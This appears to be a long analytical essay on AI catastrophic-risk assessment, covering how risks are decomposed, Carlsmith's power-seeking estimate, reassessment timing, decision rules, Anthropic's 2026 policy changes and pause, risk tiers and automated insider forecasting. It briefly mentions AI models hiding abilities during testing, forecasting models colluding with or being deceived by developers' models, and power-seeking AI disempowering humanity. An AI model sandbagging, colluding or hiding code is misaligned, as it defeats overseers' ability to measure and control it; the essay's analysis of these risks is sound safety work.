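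More detail can also make an estimate worse. When experts judge whether a state's hackers could get into a network, they can draw on what they know about past break-ins without deciding exactly how this one would happen. Splitting the question forces the assessor to choose particular routes and leave others out. The experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, in which case the combined figure doesn't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This rule seems sensible for many risks besides cyberattack.

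False precision gets worse with each extra factor. Suppose a risk model multiplies ten estimates, each typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, many will cancel, and the result will typically be off by a factor of about 3.6. If all ten are too high by that factor of 1.5, the result will be about 58 times too high. An assessor can't tell from the estimates alone which case applies. Correlated parameters and errors in shared inputs make the problem worse. For example, if an AI model hides some of its ability during testing, every risk estimate that uses its scores will be too low, however finely the assessor has divided the risk.

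Detail is also harder to publish, because it can help attackers or reveal trade secrets. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found it hard to describe some redactions without revealing what it had agreed to remove. Participants in the 2026 workshop wanted tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Jackson and colleagues report that participants also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk before anyone has a fix for it.

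### Totals that leave scenarios out

The scenarios cover only part of the risk, however finely it is divided. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to a model to account for routes to disaster that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. They wanted to estimate total risk, but found that making scenarios credible took so much detail that they had to give up breadth.

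If the individual estimates are sound, the sum of the risks from the modelled scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk. It can show that the total is too high but not that it is low enough. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% risk. If the modelled scenarios add up to 1.5%, the developer has exceeded the limit, regardless of what the model omits. If they add up to 0.6%, the regulator can't tell whether the total is within the limit, because the omitted scenarios might add 0.1% or 2%.

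A lower bound is still useful for comparing safeguards, as long as the missing scenarios wouldn't change how the safeguards rank. The assessor should also give an estimate, even a very rough one, for all the missing scenarios combined, because leaving them out treats their risk as zero, which almost nobody believes.

### Where the workshop split

The 22 experts at the workshop broadly agreed that, for many questions, a risk model should trace the steps from hazard to harm. They disagreed about how many steps it should include. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many people took each side, so it is unclear which view was more common.

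A fine-grained model can represent connections between steps that a coarse one misses. Sceptics answered that the data are too sparse and unreliable to fill in such a model. A small change in one poorly supported assumption could then swing the result, and a simpler model might be more stable and easier to understand. Participants also saw value in combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the right order of magnitude.

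Both sides could be right about different risks. An assessor can check at least some of the steps in a ransomware attack using police records, insurance claims and the thousands of attacks that happen each year, whereas loss of control has a few incidents and no agreed list of steps. Even for cyberattacks, splitting a question stops being useful once there is no better evidence for the smaller question than for the larger one.

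The right level of detail also depends on what the model is for. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system built around thresholds agreed in advance needs simple models that people can rerun the same way. A research team exploring how AI might change an attack can use a more complex model.

### Why longer lists produce higher totals

The way an assessor divides a risk can change the total estimate even when the evidence is the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. According to support theory, naming the parts of a category brings more reasons to mind, so the category seems more likely.

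Listing causes separately sometimes makes an estimate more accurate. Doing so for natural causes raised the students' total, bringing it closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing the unnatural causes separately also raised their total, from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%. The higher totals were therefore not evidence of greater accuracy.

Leaving items off a list has the opposite effect. For *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers removed several large branches for another group, which should have raised the "other" category to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%.

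Both effects can occur in AI assessments. A team that writes 50 scenarios will probably report a higher total than a team that writes five, and readers of the shorter list will probably underestimate what is missing from it. This may partly explain why the Delphi panel, which judged 24 separate risks, gave much higher figures than LEAP's experts, who answered one question about all AI catastrophes. Nobody has tested that. An easy test would be to give half of one panel the single question and the other half the list.

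### Why more steps produce lower totals

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps can push the final estimate down. The best-known example in this field is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, first circulated in 2021. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070, AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He split the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows slightly higher, invented estimates.

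| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Invented higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a safe version than an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 45% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 75% |
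| This goes on until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 45% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% |
| All six | About 5% | About 10% |

No estimate in the last column is more than ten points higher than Carlsmith's, but the total doubles. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own total to over 10%. The short note announcing this gave no new numbers for the six premises, so readers couldn't tell from it which estimates had changed. That loses one of the main advantages of splitting the question, which is showing where a change comes from.

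Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that dividing a risk into a chain of steps makes the estimate too low. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy, a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. People are reluctant to call any step almost certain. If ten steps each have a 99% chance and someone cautiously gives each one 90%, the product is about 35% instead of about 90%. People may also fail to consider that a step might be much more likely once the earlier steps have happened. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

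Carlsmith's estimates were explicitly conditional, which partly answers this concern. He also tried shorter versions of the argument and got broadly similar results. This is some reassurance, but he had already published a figure, which may have influenced his later estimates.

Nate Soares, also of the institute, reversed the structure in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that many different things could each cause a disaster, so humanity survives only if all of them go well. The same bias can then raise the risk estimate. If survival requires six things to go well and someone cautiously gives each a 75% chance, the chance of survival is 18% and the risk is 82%. Multiplying the chances of things going right therefore tends to give a higher estimate of risk than multiplying the chances of things going wrong.

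Even with the risk divided into six premises, the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave very different estimates of the total, from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to over 77% (Soares). Assessors can check for both biases by asking the same people for the total directly, and by asking again with the question divided differently. If people agree on every part but not on the total, they probably disagree about how the parts fit together. Calculating the total with a fixed formula would have hidden that disagreement.

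### The age of the evidence

One reason to repeat assessments is that a consistent bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single estimate. Assessors can reassess the risk on a fixed schedule or after an event such as a new model, or they can monitor it continuously.

If a developer reassesses risk on a fixed schedule, the evidence goes out of date between reports. Suppose the developer publishes every six months, and each report covers events up to one month before publication. Just before the next report, the newest evidence readers have is seven months old. A relevant quantity that doubles every three months would grow about fivefold in those seven months.

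| Time between reports, with a one-month lag | Age of the evidence just before the next report | Growth of a quantity that doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 months | 1.6-fold |
| Three months | 4 months | 2.5-fold |
| Six months | 7 months | 5-fold |
| One year | 13 months | 20-fold |

These numbers are realistic. Anthropic's next report may come seven months after the coverage date of its last one. METR's latest estimate is that the length of software task leading models can finish about half the time doubles roughly every three months. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, added updates between its main editions because AI was moving too fast for a yearly report, as its team explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

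However, fivefold growth in task length doesn't make a catastrophe five times as likely, or even represent a fixed increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The risk might barely change for a year and then rise sharply when models get past a bottleneck. The table therefore shows how much readers could be missing, but the risk may have changed by more or less than that.

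### Waiting for an event

Participants in the workshop reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that updates shouldn't only follow a fixed schedule, because that leads to too few updates when AI is advancing quickly and wasted work when little has changed. Jackson and colleagues list four events that could prompt an update: the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results, and evidence that one of the risk model's main assumptions is false.

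An event can prompt a reassessment only if someone notices it. The gap in Anthropic's weapons filters lasted 11 months, and a break-in from January came to light in August. Someone also has to decide whether an event is big enough to justify a reassessment. If a developer ignores any release that is less than 20% better than the last, five releases that are each 15% better will double the model's ability without prompting a reassessment. Scheduled reassessments are a useful backstop for both problems.

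Workshop participants suggested making event triggers more reliable by recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the assessors' confidence in it. When a new attack or test result appears, staff can look up which assumptions it affects and redo only those parts. This is probably the easiest improvement available, and it works better for a finely divided model, where each assumption belongs to a particular step.

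A model's public release is a poor trigger for reassessing misalignment risk, because the risk begins when staff start using the model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than assessing one model at its public release.

### The limits of continuous assessment

Continuous assessment would solve the problem of old evidence if it were accurate and required few resources. Automation makes forecasts easy to update, but the underlying tests still take people and time. METR warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that it may measure some new models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

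Frequent measurements also pick up more noise. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate rose 2.5-fold, but the intervals overlap so much that the true improvement could have been far smaller or far larger. The second interval is so wide partly because the best models had nearly saturated the test. Monthly measurements with the same test would have produced more figures without making the rate of improvement much clearer.

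More frequent reports also produce more false alarms. Suppose an assessor investigates any change so large that noise alone would produce it only one time in 20. On average, noise will then cause a false alarm every ten years with six-monthly reports, but about every five months with weekly ones. The assessor can set a stricter standard for the weekly figures, but will then take longer to notice a real change.

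It seems best for assessors to track a few easily measured indicators continuously, redo the affected parts of the assessment after a major event, and repeat the whole assessment at least every six months. The interval should probably shorten if AI progress speeds up. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A shorter interval would require more staff or a narrower assessment, since Anthropic's teams found three months too short in 2024.

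### What has to stay the same

A repeated assessment measures change only if the method stays the same or the assessor can separate the effect of a new method from the effect of events. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. The new tasks changed the estimates for both old and new models, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over seven months, the old doubling time implies 3.9-fold growth and the new one 5.3-fold, even though the models were the same.

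Trends can still be more reliable than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how the analysis treats the time people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could make the models' task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would affect every model in the same direction, so the trend would mostly hold. An assessor with an imperfect method may therefore learn more by keeping it for several rounds than by improving it each time.

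For two assessments to be comparable, these things have to stay fixed:

- the definition of harm, with any sum of money adjusted for inflation
- the length of the period, since "within five years" and "by 2030" drift apart
- the list of scenarios and the way the assessor divides them into steps
- the baseline, such as a world without AI or one with last year's models
- the assumption about which safeguards work
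- the tests, the scoring and the effort put into getting the best out of the model
- the people who give the estimates and the rule for combining their answers

Murray and colleagues rejected tests scored by another AI system, partly because old results could not be compared with new ones once the scorer was updated. Rewriting thresholds causes the same problem, and so does using labels that can rise because of uncertainty alone, as Anthropic's misalignment rating did in August.

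Assessment methods sometimes have to change because models saturate tests, experts leave panels and attackers invent new techniques. The assessor can then use both the old and new methods in the same round once. Suppose the old method gave 2% in January and gives 3% in July, while the new one gives 5% in July. Someone who sees only the 2% and the 5% will think the risk has grown 2.5-fold. The two July results show that it grew 1.5-fold by the old method and that the rest of the increase came from changing methods. This comparison doesn't work once models have saturated the old test, so the assessor has to introduce the replacement before then.

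An assessor who thinks of a new kind of attack in July should give it a separate line and say whether it was already possible in January. If it was, the January total was too low, and adding the scenario only to the July figure would make it look as if the danger had arisen since January.

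## How assessments affect decisions about AI systems

Two people can agree on every number in an assessment and still disagree about whether a developer should release the model, because they follow different decision rules. Four rules are common for AI systems:

- Act when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning that it can do something dangerous that the developer or a regulator specified in advance.
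- Act when the estimated risk exceeds a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- Weigh the risk against the benefits, and act if the risk is larger.
- Act on marginal risk, given what competitors already offer.

### Applying the rules to one model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has built a hosted model that is good at hacking. Assessors estimate a 0.4% yearly chance that it contributes to a cyberattack costing $100 billion, so the expected harm is $400 million a year. They estimate the benefits at $300 million a year. A rival already offers a similar model, and most attackers would use whichever one they could get, so releasing the new model would raise the yearly chance of such an attack by only 0.05 percentage points.

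| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model has passed the level of hacking ability set in advance | Wait until the safeguards required at that level are working |
| Risk threshold | 0.4% a year against a limit of 0.5% | Release |
| Risk against benefit | $400 million of harm against $300 million of benefit | Release only to vetted security firms, which account for $240 million of the benefit and $40 million of the harm |
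| Marginal risk | 0.05 points, or $50 million of added harm | Release |

The capability threshold is the easiest rule to check, but it gives the same result for a model with 200 vetted users as for one with 200 million. The risk threshold accounts for the users but depends heavily on how the developer handles uncertainty. If the experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 1.6%, the model passes when the limit applies to the central estimate and fails when it applies to the highest one. Weighing benefits is harder still, because customers who can't get this model could use the rival's instead, so some of the $300 million doesn't depend on this model.

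The marginal rule lets each developer justify its release by pointing to the other. If either model alone creates a 0.4% risk and the two together create 0.45%, each developer can truthfully report that its model adds 0.05 percentage points. But if neither released its model, the whole 0.45% risk would disappear. Anthropic cited this kind of collective action problem as its main reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026.

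### Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each capability threshold with a set of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance organization GovAI, write that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

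Under Version 3.0, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it began with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards at a comparable cost. But it now only recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals.

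Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues that the old version distorted the company's risk assessments. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, so staff were under great pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure himself. He also believes that Anthropic could have met the strictest security requirements only by pausing, perhaps for years.

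Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company may be unable to show that a risk is low and also unable to convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that stopped on its own in that position would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He accepts that stopping might sometimes be right but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

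The argument about pressure is the stronger of the two, and it applies to any rule under which an unwelcome result hurts the assessor's employer. But it doesn't show that pause commitments are a mistake, because the pressure would have been much weaker if someone outside Anthropic had decided whether a model crossed the threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they would rather Anthropic openly abandon its promise than escape it by arguing that its models added little risk. They wanted more firm commitments in its place, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker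 promises without the extra reporting.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is much harsher. Published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster, so the two are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

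The statement doesn't specify which pledges it refers to. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky explained at length. The word fits the later edits to the automated research threshold somewhat better, because they were technical and few people outside the field would have noticed them.

### Holding models back in 2026

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic cited the model's leap in hacking ability as its reason, so the link between assessment and decision is documented in this case. A June review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, partly supported the claim of a leap. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting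 software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

This decision resembles the risk-benefit answer in the invented example, since the model went to the people who could do the most good with it. Anthropic's main safety policy didn't require the decision. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the policy had removed its references to cyber operations.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* covers the order. Any link between the order and an assessment is only an inference. Three days is too short for a thorough new study, so officials probably relied on earlier tests,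 Anthropic's own documents or the first reports from users. The decision to divide users by nationality presumably reflects a judgment about who might misuse the models, since test scores can't explain it.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause releases and delay training. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from model-building teams to safety and security work.

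Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay, but assessments plausibly contributed to it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. METR published its estimate of a doubled pace in early November. But in its August report, Anthropic had rated all four risks "low" and found that no model had crossed the research threshold, so the delay doesn't seem to follow from any rule the company had published. Anthropic also decides how long the delay lasts, and will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

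The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without having promised to. At least at first, it also cost Anthropic less than the argument about competition would suggest, since ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. But one day's trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost. The announcement came 12 days after the critics' statement, so public pressure may have mattered more than any assessment.

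Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every 90 days and stopped all work during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 13% and a 90-day wait would halve its pace. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using the previous model.

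A 14-day wait leaves time to assess a model before some of its riskiest internal use. But METR had ten working days for its own tests of Mythos 5.1, and tests of that length would take up the whole wait.

Amodei's proposed legislation would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to Anthropic's old rule, except that it would apply to every developer. It fits the company's argument that such rules work only if competitors follow them too. It also partly addresses a criticism from Williams and Freund, who said that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believed this.

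### Risk tiers over a model's life

A law of this kind would need a way to decide which models to block. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) draws on a meeting of experts at Oxford University and proposes sorting models into tiers. Each tier covers a range of expected harm and has responses decided in advance. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", and a developer couldn't deploy a model in the top tier until safeguards had moved it to a lower one.

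The developer would classify each model several times. Before training, it would forecast the model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and assign a provisional tier. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft, would start immediately. Tests during training would show whether the forecast had been too low. The developer would classify the model again after the first stage of training and once more after the later stages, which add new skills and train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

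Assessors would keep classifying models after release. A model that was "risky" in March might become "dangerous" in September because a skilled terrorist group had appeared or new software tools had made the model more capable. The developer would then have to add safeguards to return it to a lower risk category. To save work, assessors could group similar old models and retest one from each group.

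Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on numerical estimates where the evidence allows. They think cyberattack is a good candidate, since small attacks will probably come before large ones and reporting systems already exist. Where numerical estimates aren't possible, they would use representative scenarios, assigning the top tier to a scenario that comes fully true and lower tiers to partial versions. They would rely on capability tests alone only as a last resort.

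Each boundary would have a safety buffer that matches the measurement error. If the limit for a tier is a 1% risk and estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the developer might have to treat any estimate above 0.5% as over the limit. The buffers would be larger in the higher tiers.

### Forecasts with inside access

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor, rather than the developer, estimate the risk. It would run a group of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months, assuming that the developer's current plans continue. If the probability passed a set level, regulators would halt development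 of frontier models while people carried out a thorough audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

The questions would be as precise as those on a betting market. In one of Abaluck's examples, the forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without extra biological safeguards, and estimate the chance that it contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least 1 million people by June 2029. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run on secure computers with no outgoing network connection, release only probabilities, and seal their reasons for regulators.

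When Abaluck wrote in June, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, so he wanted human superforecasters to supplement the models until the models matched them. The Forecasting Research Institute's July results suggest that models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but Abaluck also wants to know whether inside information improves forecasts. He suggests testing this on more frequent events, such as when new models will be released and how unreleased ones will score.

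### How developers could game each proposal

Both proposals attach serious consequences to an estimate, so they would recreate the pressure that Karnofsky describes. Under risk tiers, a developer whose estimate falls just above a boundary has a strong reason to revise its inputs downward. If the estimate is the product of ten factors, lowering each by 7% cuts the result by about half, and a reviewer might find every one of those changes reasonable. Caputo and colleagues want outside auditing for this reason, though they warn that companies could also gain undue influence over auditors and governments.

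Under Abaluck's plan, developers couldn't adjust the estimate directly, but they would still write the records it is based on. He proposes regular audits of those records and penalties for deliberate concealment, including criminal charges and loss of permission to train models. It would be harder to punish researchers who discussed their most worrying results aloud instead of writing them down.

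As with AIRO, the forecasters would be judging systems like themselves. They might cooperate with the developer's models, or those models might hide code from them. Abaluck would use forecasters from several sources and keep the developers from learning which ones, but he concedes that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding code.

### False alarms

A warning can be justified even if no disaster follows. If regulators stop development whenever the risk reaches 1%, and the forecasts are perfect, then in about 99 of every 100 cases no disaster would have happened even if development had continued. A false alarm is better defined as a forecast above the limit when the true risk is below it, but nobody can observe the true risk. The public would see expensive pauses and no disasters, and might stop supporting the rule.

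Abaluck suggests that the headline figure could be the highest of several forecast risks. This would make false alarms common. Suppose five separate risks are each truly 0.5%, the limit is 1% and forecasts are typically off by a factor of two. Each forecast has about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. If the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five does. The rule can also miss real danger, because five risks of 0.8% are each below the limit but together make the chance of a disaster about 4%.

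Regulators could act only after the forecast has stayed high for several weeks. That would filter out random noise but not a mistake that all the forecasting models share, and it would delay the response to a real danger.

Risk tiers have a similar trade-off. With the buffer described above, a model whose true risk is 0.5% would be rated over the threshold about half the time. But crossing it usually means adding a safeguard, which is far less disruptive than halting development, so more false alarms are acceptable.

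### Who sets the acceptable risk

At present, developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, even under the EU's Code, although the AI Office can challenge them. The American government's order in June was an exception, since it overrode a company's decision about who could use its models. Caputo and colleagues think governments should decide after public deliberation, perhaps drawing on surveys or on the risks people already accept elsewhere. Companies would still do much of the technical work, since they know their models best.

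Abaluck does not specify the level of risk at which AI development should stop. He considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable and notes that even a modest extinction risk could justify a shutdown. In September, the AI models in AIRO estimated a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. With a limit of 10%, development would stop only if that estimate rose a thousandfold, whereas a limit of 0.005% would already have stopped it.

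A government would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If 20 models each stay just below a limit of 0.1% a year and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 2% a year. A limit on the total would avoid this, but somebody would have to divide it among the developers and reserve a share for new ones. Under a marginal rule, established companies could use up the whole allowance before a new company released anything.

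People also disagree about how low the risk can go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even the practices Anthropic presents as an example are "woefully inadequate".

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right, a strict limit on risk would stop development for years. Amodei would expect careful developers to meet such a limit much sooner.
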